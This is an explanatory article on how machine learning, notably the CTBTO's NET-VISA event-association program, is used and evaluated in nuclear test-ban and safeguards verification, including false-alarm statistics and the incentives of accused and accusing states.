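# Trusting Machine Learning in Arms Treaty Verification When Parties Have Incentives to Deceive

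## How arms treaties are checked and where machine learning enters

Nuclear arms treaties ban some activities, such as test explosions, and limit others, such as how many missiles a country may deploy. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state keeps such a treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes three main forms. International inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons keep their civilian nuclear material out of bombs. The United States and Russia long counted each other's missiles and bombers under a series of two-party treaties. A worldwide network of sensors records traces of nuclear explosions in the ground, sea and air.

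All this produces more data than people can look through, and machine learning now helps to sort it. Machine learning programs derive their rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Lueck (2019), in *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control*, expected such programs to make verification faster and more precise, whether they analyzed satellite pictures, video or seismic recordings. In a treaty dispute, however, the state under examination may want the system to miss something, and its accuser may want it to find something.

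### Four steps from a signal to a verdict

In disputes over treaty findings, people often conflate four steps that are better kept separate. Detection means establishing that something happened, such as the ground shaking, someone opening a container, or a new building going up. Location means establishing where and when it happened. Identification means deciding what the event was, for example an explosion or an earthquake. Judging compliance means deciding whether the identified event breaks the treaty.

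Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A large mine blast is an explosion but violates no treaty. A nuclear explosion over the open ocean could be detected, located and identified without it being clear which state set it off. In February 2026, the body that monitors nuclear testing described two tiny tremors from June 2020 that its sensors had detected and located (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the level of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which it can identify an event as consistent with a nuclear test. (Yield, the energy of an explosion, is usually measured in tonnes of TNT.) It added that nobody could confidently assess the cause of the tremors from that data alone.

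The steps also require different kinds of authority. Detection and location are measurements, and experts from hostile countries can often agree on them. Identification is still a question of fact, but it depends on models of what explosions and earthquakes look like, and experts can disagree about the models. Compliance is a legal and political judgement, which governments have been careful to keep for themselves.

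### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (the test-ban treaty) outlaws all nuclear explosions. When Tonga ratified it in July 2026, the treaty had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation* (2026). It is not in force because all of 44 named states must ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing. A July 2026 fact sheet from CTBTO (2026) lists the nine states as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

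The test-ban organization in Vienna (CTBTO) publishes these figures. It is formally still a preparatory commission, and its job is to build a monitoring system that works on the day the treaty takes effect. This International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The treaty fixes the number of stations of each type, and CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number that had passed the organization's technical checks by the end of 2025.

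| Station type | What it records | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground vibrations, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground vibrations, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for human hearing | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles; at 40 stations also gases | 80 | 73 |
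| All stations | | 321 | 293 |

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations record the energy an explosion releases, which looks much the same whether it came from plutonium or from a large amount of conventional explosive. Evidence that an explosion was nuclear has to come from radioactive particles or gases, and after an underground test these reach the air only if some escape. Even then, readings need careful interpretation because the atmosphere always contains a shifting background of radioactive xenon. The organization has been studying this background since 2008 to tell suspicious readings from ordinary ones.

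The data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where software groups the signals into events and lists them in an automatic bulletin. Analysts then correct this list to produce the reviewed bulletin. Under the treaty (CTBTO, 2023), the centre also screens events. It computes how well each event fits agreed criteria for natural events and for non-nuclear man-made events, and it screens out those that fit. An event that stays on the list has only failed to meet these criteria, which is a much weaker result than a finding that it was a nuclear test.

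The centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements" on what any event was, and those judgements belong to the member states. A state may ask the centre for expert help in identifying an event, have it apply the state's own screening criteria, or supply software for it to run. In each case the output counts as that state's product. These clauses were drafted in the 1990s, but they would also cover a machine learning model from a national laboratory, and the model's output would count as the state's claim.

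Two further parts of the scheme cannot operate until the treaty enters into force. An Executive Council of member states would consider complaints about compliance, and inspectors could carry out on-site inspections where a state suspects a violation. Until the treaty is in force, the test-ban organization can detect and locate events and in some cases help identify them, but no treaty body exists to judge whether a state has complied.

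### Safeguards and the US-Russian limits

Safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

The procedure starts with each state declaring what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure and count the material and compare the results with the declaration. They also compare the design of a plant with the drawings the state has submitted. Between visits, as NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains, video cameras watch places such as spent fuel stores, and seals on reactor components give evidence of any tampering. Location is nearly trivial at declared sites, because the agency knows where it put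 the camera. Detection means noticing that something moved, and identification means deciding whether the movement was ordinary plant work, which an inspector does using the operator's records.

The agency's staff then weigh the declarations, inspection results and other information and draw a safeguards conclusion about the state (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*). Questions of non-compliance go to the agency's Board of Governors, where states vote. The staff can also decline to draw a conclusion. Iran kept inspectors away from almost all its sites, so the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the Iranian material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Board treats the lack of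 access as a compliance issue in itself (IAEA, 2026).

The agency has limited means of its own for finding secret sites. Baker notes that inspectors receive voluntary tips from national intelligence services, which have spies and satellites. Such a tip may be sound, but it comes from a government that has its own view of the accused state.

The United States and Russia had no outside body to judge compliance with New START, their last treaty on long-range nuclear forces. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Each side carried out all four steps on the other. It used its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means, and checked what it found against a shared database, short-notice inspections and notifications, which numbered about 2,000 a year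 according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. The two governments could raise anything that looked wrong in a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where neither could outvote the other.

That arrangement has ended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that the two sides made eighteen inspection visits a year before the pandemic, and that President Vladimir Putin halted access in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States did not accept a Russian offer to keep to the central limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites expired with the treaty, just as satellites became each side's main remaining way to check the other.

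### Where machine learning comes in

In each of these systems, machine learning is used in the early steps, while people still judge compliance. It groups seismic signals into events, sorts explosions from earthquakes, picks out the seconds of camera footage an inspector should watch, and searches satellite pictures for new construction. The most official example dates from 2025, when the states' technical experts accepted a program named NET-VISA as the new starting point for the analysts who produce the reviewed bulletin.

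Such a model normally outputs a probability. In Lueck's example, an image program rates a picture 72 percent likely to show a person, 19 percent an animal and 9 percent a car, and the programmer decides what to do with the numbers. In verification, someone has to choose how high the probability must be for an analyst to review an event. A lower cutoff catches more real violations but also sends analysts more innocent events. Every cutoff involves this trade-off, and the choice is partly political because it determines how often innocent states come under suspicion.

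A monitoring system's detection threshold is the smallest event it finds with a stated probability. If a seismic network detects 90 percent of magnitude 3.5 earthquakes in a region, and a smaller share of weaker ones, its 90 percent threshold there is magnitude 3.5. A false alarm is an innocent event that a system flags as suspicious, such as a quarry blast that a classifier marks as a possible nuclear test.

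Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A model faces such a shift if it learned from explosions in hard rock at one test site and then has to judge a signal from soft rock on another continent. The problem is especially serious for nuclear tests because there are so few recent ones. States have tested on ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 in the five decades before. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* reports that the monitoring network detected all six tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, but six tests by one country cover little of the range of signals that nuclear tests can produce.

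Adversarial manipulation means deliberately changing a model's input, training data or surroundings to make the model err. Lueck cites researchers who altered a stop sign so that a program classified it as a right-of-way sign. Others altered a picture of a washing machine, printed it and photographed the print, and the program still classified it as a safe. The second experiment matters more for treaties because it showed that a manipulation can still work when photographed by a real camera.

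A model is opaque if people cannot inspect and check its reasons for an output. A deep neural network may rate a tremor 93 percent likely to be an explosion using millions of parameters, none of which corresponds to anything a seismologist could dispute. This limits the value of a right in the test-ban treaty, which entitles every member state to obtain the techniques the data centre uses in its processing. A state that received older software could follow its reasoning line by line, whereas a state that received an opaque model could rerun the calculation and confirm the 93 percent without learning why the model gave that figure.

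### Why most flags would be false

Even a good classifier can raise many false alarms for each violation it detects, simply because violations are rare and innocent events are common. The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real system.

Suppose a network records 40,000 innocent events in a year, mostly earthquakes and mine blasts, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them as possible nuclear tests. That makes 40 false alarms. Suppose also that one real test takes place that year, and that the classifier catches a real test with probability 0.9. The share of flags that are real is then

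0.9 / (0.9 + 40) ≈ 0.022

or about 2 percent. Roughly one flag in 45 points to a real test. The general formula is *nd* / (*nd* + *Nf*), where *n* is the number of real tests, *d* the probability of catching one, *N* the number of innocent events and *f* the rate at which the classifier wrongly flags them.

Catching every real test would raise the share of flags that are real only from 2.2 to 2.4 percent. Reducing false alarms matters far more. If their rate fell tenfold, to 0.01 percent, 18 percent of flags would be real. For a flag to be at least as likely true as false, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent event in 44,000. If states tested once in ten years instead of every year, the share at the original error rates would fall from 2.2 percent to about 0.2 percent.

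Accuracy is a poor measure here. The classifier in the example is right about 99.9 percent of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be useless and still score above 99.99 percent, because it would be wrong only once in 40,001 events.

The classifier is still useful, because it leaves an analyst with 41 events a year to examine instead of 40,001. The analyst then needs evidence of another kind. If a second check cleared 99 of every 100 false alarms and kept a real test with probability 0.9, about two thirds of the events that survived both checks would be real. This is the statistical case for running four sensor technologies side by side, but it holds only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. Two models trained on the same recordings will tend to make the same mistakes, so treating them as independent checks overstates the evidence.

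So a flag that justifies an hour of an analyst's time is far from enough to justify an accusation, because although the arithmetic is the same, a false accusation does more harm than a wasted hour.

### Opponents who adapt and accusers who choose

The discussion so far has treated the classifier's error rates as fixed. A weather forecaster can measure her accuracy on last year's weather because the weather does not react to forecasts, but governments do react to how they are monitored. The figure of 0.9 in the example would have to come from past tests, which took place before the classifier existed and so were not designed to evade it. A state planning a secret test can study the published method and choose conditions in which it performs badly. How far the 0.9 would then fall depends on what that state knows and what resources it has, so it can't be measured using old recordings.

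The older system of nuclear safeguards, which used no machine learning, concentrated on the facilities that states declared, and by Baker's account it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. A performance figure calculated at its declared plants might have looked excellent, even though the programme that mattered was elsewhere. The Iraqi case led governments to strengthen the system greatly.

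Baker also finds that the strongest system of each type has had no known major failure. This is evidence against the view that determined states always get away with cheating. But the record leaves out violations that were never detected, so it may overstate a system's reliability most where the system is weakest.

The state being checked also controls some of the equipment, because under the test-ban treaty countries own and operate the monitoring stations they host. The only station the organization certified in 2025 is in China. The treaty addresses this with rules for authenticating data and by allowing the organization's staff to enter stations and check the equipment. Because the network is worldwide, each state controls only part of the equipment that would record its own test. Even so, a model trained on years of station data also learns from any flaws in the data.

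The accuser's incentive gets less attention, perhaps because the accuser usually pays for the technology. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny, while the UN's disarmament chief was warning against any return to testing. Whether or not the accusation is true, a government that wants to test again benefits if a rival seems to have tested first, and a doubtful finding may help it about as much as a solid one.

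An accuser can mislead without falsifying anything. Suppose, again for illustration, that one innocent event in a hundred happens near a rival's military site. With 40 false alarms a year, chance alone would produce one near such a site about every two and a half years. A government could publish that alarm, describe the classifier's output accurately, and stay silent about all the others. Outsiders would need to know the total number of flags to judge the accusation, but a state that runs its own model on its own secret data does not have to disclose it.

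A state that really has tested can use the same statistics, pointing out that 98 percent of such flags are false and asking why this one should be different. It can also refuse to open a site by citing secrets unrelated to the treaty. The treaty gives this right to innocent and guilty states alike, so a refusal proves little by itself.

Shared data reduce some of this. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025), Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organization, told a UN meeting in September 2025 that his network had helped debunk claims that earthquakes in Iran were nuclear tests. The correction was credible because the readings went to every member state and did not come from a party to the dispute.

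The test-ban treaty's article on verification forbids states to interfere with monitoring or abuse the right to verify. It also bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from inspection teams. It has no similar rule about who may build or train the software used in verification. The existing rules will bind states only once the treaty receives its nine missing ratifications.

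## NET-VISA: finding events in test-ban monitoring data

A tremor has to be detected before governments can argue about whether it was a nuclear test. At the International Data Centre, software does the initial detection. It must work out which signals from stations around the world came from the same earthquake or explosion, a step seismologists call association. NET-VISA, which the states' experts accepted in 2025, associates signals and locates the events that produced them. Other models try to tell explosions from earthquakes.

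### From station signals to a reviewed bulletin

Processing begins at each station separately. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the standard detector, which compares the average strength of the recording over a short window with the average over a longer one. When the ratio passes a set threshold, the software logs a detection with the time, the amplitude and the estimated direction the wave came from. Because the method ignores the shape of the signal, it works for any kind of event, but it also responds to wind, traffic and anything else that shakes the ground near the station.

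The next step is association, which groups detections by the event that caused them. Suppose that stations in Norway, Kazakhstan and Australia each log a detection within 15 minutes of each other. Seismic waves travel at known speeds, so a single event at the right place and time could explain all three, but so could three small tremors, each close to one station. Many events happen every day, and many detections belong to no event, so the number of possible groupings is enormous.

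Since 2001 the data centre has used a program named Global Association for this. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011) describes how the program searches a grid of cells covering the Earth's surface, with extra cells at depths where earthquakes have happened before. The program assumes that an event in a given cell caused a given detection, predicts when the waves should have reached other stations, and collects the detections that fit. It keeps candidate events that meet fixed criteria.

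The centre runs this search three times on the same data. The first automatic bulletin appears after one hour and uses only the stations that send data continuously. The software then requests recordings from auxiliary stations for the events in that bulletin, and produces fuller versions after four and six hours. Analysts start from the six-hour version. They correct arrival times, add signals that the software overlooked, delete events that the evidence does not support, split events that the software merged, and look for events that it missed. The events they accept go into a full list. The reviewed bulletin contains only those with strong enough evidence, including detections at three or more primary stations.

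Global Association considers only the stations that detected something, and analysts spend much of their time correcting the resulting errors. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* that this produces false events because the network is sparse, so unrelated signals from distant stations often fit a single imaginary event by chance. If a sensitive station near the supposed event recorded nothing, an analyst will suspect that the event never happened, but the program doesn't take this into account. Kvaerna et al. (2011) began work on adding station detection probabilities to Global Association, while NET-VISA's developers replaced the whole calculation.

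### How NET-VISA scores an event

NET-VISA grew out of a March 2009 workshop that brought machine learning researchers together with the test-ban organization's seismologists. Its developers, mainly at the organization and the University of California, Berkeley, built a probabilistic model of how detections arise. The program uses this model to infer which events most probably caused the detections.

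The model includes a probability that an event of a given size happens at a given place. This combines a map of past earthquakes with a small uniform probability everywhere on Earth, so that the program can still find an event where none has happened before. For every station, the model also has a probability of detecting an event of a given size, depth and distance, and a curve for how far measured times, directions and amplitudes usually stray from the predicted ones. Finally, it has a rate at which each station logs detections that no event caused. The basic formula is Bayes' rule:

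P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

In words, the probability of a set of events, given the detections, is proportional to how plausible those events were beforehand, multiplied by how probable the detections would be if the events had happened. For a single candidate event *e*, the program compares the case in which the event happened with the case in which all its signals were noise. A simplified version, which leaves out echoes and later waves, is

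score(*e*) = λ(*e*) × [product over detecting stations of π(*e*) *g*(*x*) / ν(*x*)] × [product over the other working stations of 1 − π(*e*)]

Here λ(*e*) is how often events like *e* happen, π(*e*) is the probability that a station detects *e*, *g*(*x*) is how well the station's measurement *x* fits the event, and ν(*x*) is how often noise alone produces such a measurement. A score above 1 means the event explains the signals better than noise does. The program drops candidates that score below 1.

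An invented example with three stations shows what the last factor does. Suppose that events of a certain size start in a given region, within a given few seconds, with probability 1 in 100,000. Stations A and B both log signals with the right time and direction. Station A logs a matching signal for 90 percent of these events and station B for 80 percent, and noise would produce a match at either station with probability 1 in 1,000. A's signal multiplies the score by 900 and B's by 800, which raises it from 0.00001 to 7.2, and the outcome then depends on station C.

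| Station C | Factor | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 90% of such events; logged a matching signal | 900 | 6,480 | Keep |
| Detects 90% of such events; logged nothing | 0.1 | 0.72 | Drop |
| Detects 20% of such events; logged nothing | 0.8 | 5.76 | Keep |

A program that used only A and B could not tell the last two cases apart. The map of past earthquakes can also affect whether a candidate passes. If the same signals pointed to a region where events are a hundred times rarer, every score would fall a hundredfold. The candidate with three matching signals would still pass easily, at about 65, but the candidate with two would fail.

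NET-VISA cannot try every possible set of events, so it starts from individual detections and proposes an event that could have caused each one. It then alternates between reassigning signals to whichever event fits them best and trying 100 random changes to an event's place, time, depth and magnitude, keeping the best. This search may miss the most probable set of events even when the model is right.

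The model's parameters are estimated largely from the analysts' past lists of events. For years the program re-estimated many of them every week from the previous 60 days of data. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei et al., 2025) describes a change to estimates based on five to ten years of data, which then stay fixed for a year or longer. Weekly updates adapt quickly when a station breaks down or a new one opens, but fixed estimates treat signals consistently from month to month. Fixed estimates also have an advantage in a dispute, because a state that reruns the calculation months later should be able to use the same parameters.

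### Test results since 2009

The early evaluations used the analysts' full list as the correct answer. Le Bras, Russell and colleagues (2011), in *Machine Learning at the CTBTO*, compared NET-VISA with the six-hour automatic bulletin on one week of data from March 2009. The analysts' list for that week had 832 events. The paper's percentages imply that Global Association missed 253 of these and NET-VISA missed 105. The gain was largest for weak events. Between magnitudes 3 and 4, NET-VISA found 86 percent of events and Global Association found 67 percent, while above magnitude 4 they found 93 and 87 percent.

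The comparison was if anything unfair to NET-VISA, because the analysts had built their list by correcting Global Association's. Le Bras and colleagues therefore also used regional earthquake catalogues from the United States, Japan, Europe and Central Asia, which come from denser local networks. The catalogues confirmed 101 of the 296 events that NET-VISA listed in these regions, and 73 of the 117 that the analysts listed. NET-VISA thus found 28 more confirmed events than the analysts, but it also listed 195 unconfirmed events to their 44. Some of the unconfirmed events were probably real, because the Central Asian catalogue also lacked 39 events that the analysts had accepted.

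Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, reported a larger test on all the data from 2013. The benchmark was 292 events that other seismologists had located independently. The table compares this test with the early one and with a year of routine operation, during which the data centre ran both programs in parallel on the same detections.

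| Data | Benchmark | Global Association found | NET-VISA found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, March 2009 | Analysts' full list, 832 events | 70% | 87% |
| The year 2013 | Independent catalogue, 292 events | 34% | 46% |
| July 2018 to July 2019 | Reviewed bulletin | 70% | 86% |

The 2013 result matters most for judging the whole system because it shows that the analysts' list is an imperfect measure of what happened. The analysts found only 126 of the 292 events, fewer than NET-VISA's 135. Another 144 events appeared on none of the lists, though many of these were probably too weak for a sparse global network to detect.

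The evidence on false events is less favorable to NET-VISA than the evidence on missed ones. In the year of parallel operation, 53 percent of NET-VISA's events had no counterpart in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 56 percent of Global Association's. But NET-VISA's list was about 16 percent longer, so it had roughly 9 percent more unmatched events in total. An unmatched event is not always false, because the reviewed bulletin leaves out real events with too few detections. A user who wants fewer missed events will probably accept the extra unmatched ones. The developers did so explicitly when they tuned the program, because they gave a false event a tenth of the weight of a missed one.

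The sources disagree about how accurately NET-VISA locates events. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA locates events better than Global Association and misses 60 percent fewer of them. But in the 2013 test, for the 93 events that all three lists contained, the average location error was 90 kilometres for NET-VISA, 75 for Global Association and 19 for the analysts. An error of 90 kilometres could place an event on the wrong side of a border, so an automatic location should not support an accusation until an analyst has corrected it.

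Few nuclear explosions have been available for testing the program. Le Bras and colleagues (2011) trained it on data from before May 2009 and then gave it the detections from North Korea's test of that month, in an area with hardly any earthquakes. It found the event and linked signals from 53 stations to it, while Global Association had linked 39 using the same detections. *Simulation of operational results of NET-VISA on a three-month historical data set* (Le Bras, Kushida and colleagues, 2021) describes three months of reprocessed data from 2016, including an announced nuclear test, that the organization later prepared for the member states' experts. These results show that the program can find a clear explosion in a quiet region. They provide little evidence about weaker explosions, because Global Association had also listed every North Korean test. In 2019, Le Bras and colleagues planned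 to add artificial explosions under difficult conditions, which is the only way to get such evidence while real tests remain rare.

### Routine use in 2025 and 2026

NET-VISA was part of the daily work years before the 2025 decision. The data centre started running it alongside Global Association in July 2017. From January 2018, all analysts used it as a second source. After working through Global Association's list, they looked at the events that only NET-VISA had proposed. Since June 2018 it has processed hydroacoustic and infrasound detections as well as seismic ones.

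It took another seven years for NET-VISA to become the analysts' first source. In *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) were still testing it in a copy of the full chain of three bulletins, with an analyst judging the results. Working Group B, the technical body of the signatory states, made the decision at its 65th session. NORSAR (2025), the Norwegian institute that operates six of the network's stations, says the session took place in the weeks just before a September 2025 conference in Vienna. According to CTBTO, the group's waveform experts reviewed six presentations on the plan. The working group then accepted the version of NET-VISA's bulletin with long-term estimates as the analysts' starting point, and agreed that authorized users in member states should also receive it.

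This approved the switch but did not carry it out, and in March 2026 Kitov still described Global Association's list as the one analysts start from. The safest description in 2026 is that NET-VISA has been in daily use as a second source for eight years and has been approved to become the first.

### Scoring candidates by the stations that should have detected them

NET-VISA's treatment of missing signals can also be used to check events that another program has already formed, as Cohen and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and Israel's national data centre did in an April 2026 paper. They compared 587,407 events from the one-hour automatic bulletin, covering October 2013 to November 2023, with the analysts' full list. They counted an event as valid if the analysts' list had a unique match within 5 degrees and 60 seconds that shared signals from at least two stations. By this measure, analysts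 had rejected more than 58 percent of the automatic events.

For each candidate event, the method finds the place, time, depth and magnitude that best fit the signals. It then estimates how likely the detecting stations were to detect such an event and how likely the other stations were to miss it, and measures how well the arrival times fit and how well the amplitudes fit. A logistic regression combines these four results with the event's depth, its magnitude and some station counts, using fixed weights, to produce a probability. An analyst who sees a low probability can therefore check whether the cause was, for example, a mismatch in amplitude or a sensitive station that recorded nothing.

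Cohen and colleagues trained the classifier on data up to November 2022 and tested it on the 61,658 events of the following year. They set each version of the classifier to keep 95 percent of valid events and measured how many false ones it rejected. With only depth, magnitude and station counts, it rejected 30 percent of false events. Adding the fit of times and amplitudes raised this to 35 percent, and adding the scores for detecting and non-detecting stations raised it to 59 percent. Most of the useful information was thus in which stations detected the event and which did not, as analysts had long assumed.

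The readable method performed worse than a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is much harder to follow. The random forest rejected 64 percent using the raw station patterns and 72 percent when it also received the experts' scores. In simulations, though, the readable method beat the random forest on raw data at every sample size, with the largest advantage when there were few training examples. This advantage could matter whenever the network changes. An earlier classifier for false events lost 25 to 30 percent of its performance when Le Bras and colleagues (2011) trained it on data from a different period, which they attributed to stations joining or leaving the network in between.

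The volume of data is so large that even a setting of 95 percent would lose many valid events. If the test year had the same share of false events as the whole dataset, the readable classifier would remove about 21,000 false events and lose about 1,300 valid ones. Nearly all the lost events would be small earthquakes, but they would not be a random sample of valid events. The classifier rejects events that look unlike those analysts have accepted before, and a nuclear test may look unusual too.

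A better use of the score is to direct analysts' attention without deleting any events. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues reported in 2025 that low scores on events the analysts had kept were often a sign of errors in the data. In one case from their paper *Identifying Misformed Events Using Classification Techniques and Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores*, the automatic list marked two stations as having detected nothing. The score rose sharply when the analysts' list corrected both to detections.

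Cohen and colleagues also deliberately left the event's location out of the classifier's inputs, although it would have improved prediction. A state that wanted to avoid detection could exploit a rule that judged events partly by where they happened. Location affects their classifier's result only through the distances to the stations. NET-VISA, by contrast, includes past seismicity directly in its score. For a strong event this makes hardly any difference. North Korea's 2013 test scored 821.5 points after losing 12.7 for its location. For a candidate with only a few weak signals, the same deduction could be decisive, so states have good reason to ask how large the uniform part of the location probability is.

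### What states can check for themselves

States can question NET-VISA's results because the model consists of quantities that seismologists already use. If a state thinks that NET-VISA overrates a station's sensitivity, it can compare the program's detection probability with the station's record. Cohen and colleagues found this kind of error in their own model, which tended to overestimate how often stations detect events, probably because they had fitted it to the analysts' cleaner list. The error predictably makes real events with missing signals look false. It would be much harder to trace in an opaque model.

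States also receive the recordings, so a government that distrusts the bulletin can analyse the original signals itself. Governments with their own seismologists can do this now. The right is less useful to others, and CTBTO has been trying to change that. Since 2022, 17 states have set up or revived a national data centre under its programme, and 19 have received equipment. Independent researchers need a contract for access, and at the end of 2025 there were 28 such contracts, with 60 users in 13 countries. The data behind the 58 percent figure are not public, so most academics could not recalculate it.

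Wider access also gives an accuser more innocent events to choose from. Miljanovic Tamarit and colleagues note that the automatic bulletins are the first of the centre's products that would indicate a suspicious explosion, and more than half of the events on the one-hour list are false. Every member state can check whether an event remained after review, but an accusation based on it may have had its intended effect by then.

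### Would analysts notice an event that the software never listed?

Analysts can remove false events more easily than they can find missing ones, because a false event appears on their screen with its signals attached, while a missing event is a few unexplained detections among many others. Still, in the March 2009 week their list had 22 events above magnitude 4 that Global Association had missed. According to Kitov, about 60 percent of the events in the reviewed bulletin start from the automatic list. The rest come from other procedures, including searches from scratch and scanning software, so analysts don't find all of the other 40 percent unaided.

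In a trial before NET-VISA entered daily use, two analysts reviewed 116 additional events it had proposed for three days whose full list was already finished. They accepted 42 as real, and six met the standard for the reviewed bulletin. Their colleagues had missed these events under normal working conditions, with the recordings available. After the analysts began using NET-VISA as a second source, their full list grew by 4.6 percent compared with the preceding 1,200 days.

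Kitov reports a larger gap. He helped develop waveform cross-correlation, a method that searches recordings for signals closely resembling those of a known earlier event. Experienced analysts at the data centre reviewed the events it proposed and confirmed enough to add 50 to 70 percent to the reviewed bulletin for the days and areas studied. Kitov is assessing his own method, and the events were mostly small, but analysts had not found them without it. Analysts therefore often would not notice a weak event that the automatic program missed. The program and the analysts are much less likely to both miss a stronger event, which dozens of stations would record.

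This is harder to measure now that NET-VISA supplies the list of events analysts start from. Le Bras and colleagues warned in 2011 that the starting list probably influences analysts. NET-VISA then learns its probabilities from the list the analysts produce and is evaluated against it. If NET-VISA regularly missed some kind of event and the analysts missed it too, its estimates would reflect the omission and its test scores would not fall. Comparisons that once favoured Global Association will start to favour NET-VISA.

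Le Bras and colleagues suggested having two equally experienced analysts process the same few days of data, each starting from a different program's list. The experiment would be too expensive to run for long, but even a short run would show how much the starting list affects the results. Independent catalogues from dense regional networks are another check, though they cover only some parts of the world.

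A second program would help only if it caught events that NET-VISA missed. Global Association would add little, since in the 2013 test it found at most six of the 292 independently located events that NET-VISA had missed. Cross-correlation can pick up much weaker signals, but it needs a past event nearby as a template, so it can't help at a site with no recorded history. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* describes a successor to NET-VISA that works directly on the recordings and combines waveform matching with the ability to locate events in new places. It could find signals that never pass a station's detection threshold, which neither NET-VISA nor any check on its list of detections can do.

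## Models that classify explosions and estimate their yield

The reviewed bulletin lists each event's location, time and magnitude, but not its cause. For decades, seismologists identified causes from a few physical measurements, and most newer models still learn from the same ones.

### What separates an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. The push mainly produces compression waves (P waves), which reach a seismic station first. The sliding produces strong shear waves (S waves), which arrive later. Explosions also put more of their energy into fast vibrations than earthquakes do (Woods, Kedar and Helmberger, 1993, *ML:Mo as a Regional Seismic Discriminant*).

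The best-known test for telling explosions from earthquakes compares two magnitudes of the same event. Body-wave magnitude (mb) is measured from P waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from slow waves that travel along its surface. For a given mb, earthquakes tend to have a larger Ms than explosions. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (Selby, 2015) reports that the International Data Centre uses this comparison as one of four provisional screening criteria. *Investigation of Full Moment Tensor Solutions for Earthquakes and Announced Nuclear Tests* lists two other common screening methods, the ratio of P-wave to S-wave energy and the depth of the source, and warns that the methods may not screen all relevant events.

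In 2009 the data centre drew the line between the two groups at

Ms = 1.25 × mb − 2.2

and applied it to events of mb 3.5 or more. If an event lay above the line by more than a margin for error, the software screened it out as a probable earthquake. North Korea's nuclear test of May 2009 nearly met that condition. It had an mb of 4.5, for which the line gives an Ms of about 3.4, and the network measured 3.6. The test was therefore on the earthquake side of the line, and only the margin for error kept it on the list of possible explosions.

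Koch reanalysed the recordings in *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event* and found that one of the 15 stations had measured nothing distinguishable from noise, while seven stations the bulletin had left out had usable signals. These corrections raised the average Ms to 3.74, further onto the earthquake side. Koch concluded that the software might well have screened the test out with these readings. More accurate data would have made the result worse because the rule fitted North Korea badly. Selby notes that all three tests the country had announced by then had a higher Ms than other explosions of similar mb, and that nobody fully understands the physical basis of the rule.

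The size of the margin matters as much as the line. *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis* (2012), a set of slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, applied two error calculations to the same 2009 test. The commonly used calculation rejected the explosion hypothesis, even with an improved slope for the line, but a corrected calculation that included the model's own error did not.

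Small events produce surface waves too weak for distant stations to detect, so there is no Ms to compare. Seismologists instead use the ratio of P-wave to S-wave amplitude at stations within a few hundred kilometres, which works at much lower magnitudes. This method requires nearby stations and recordings of known earthquakes and explosions from the same region for comparison.

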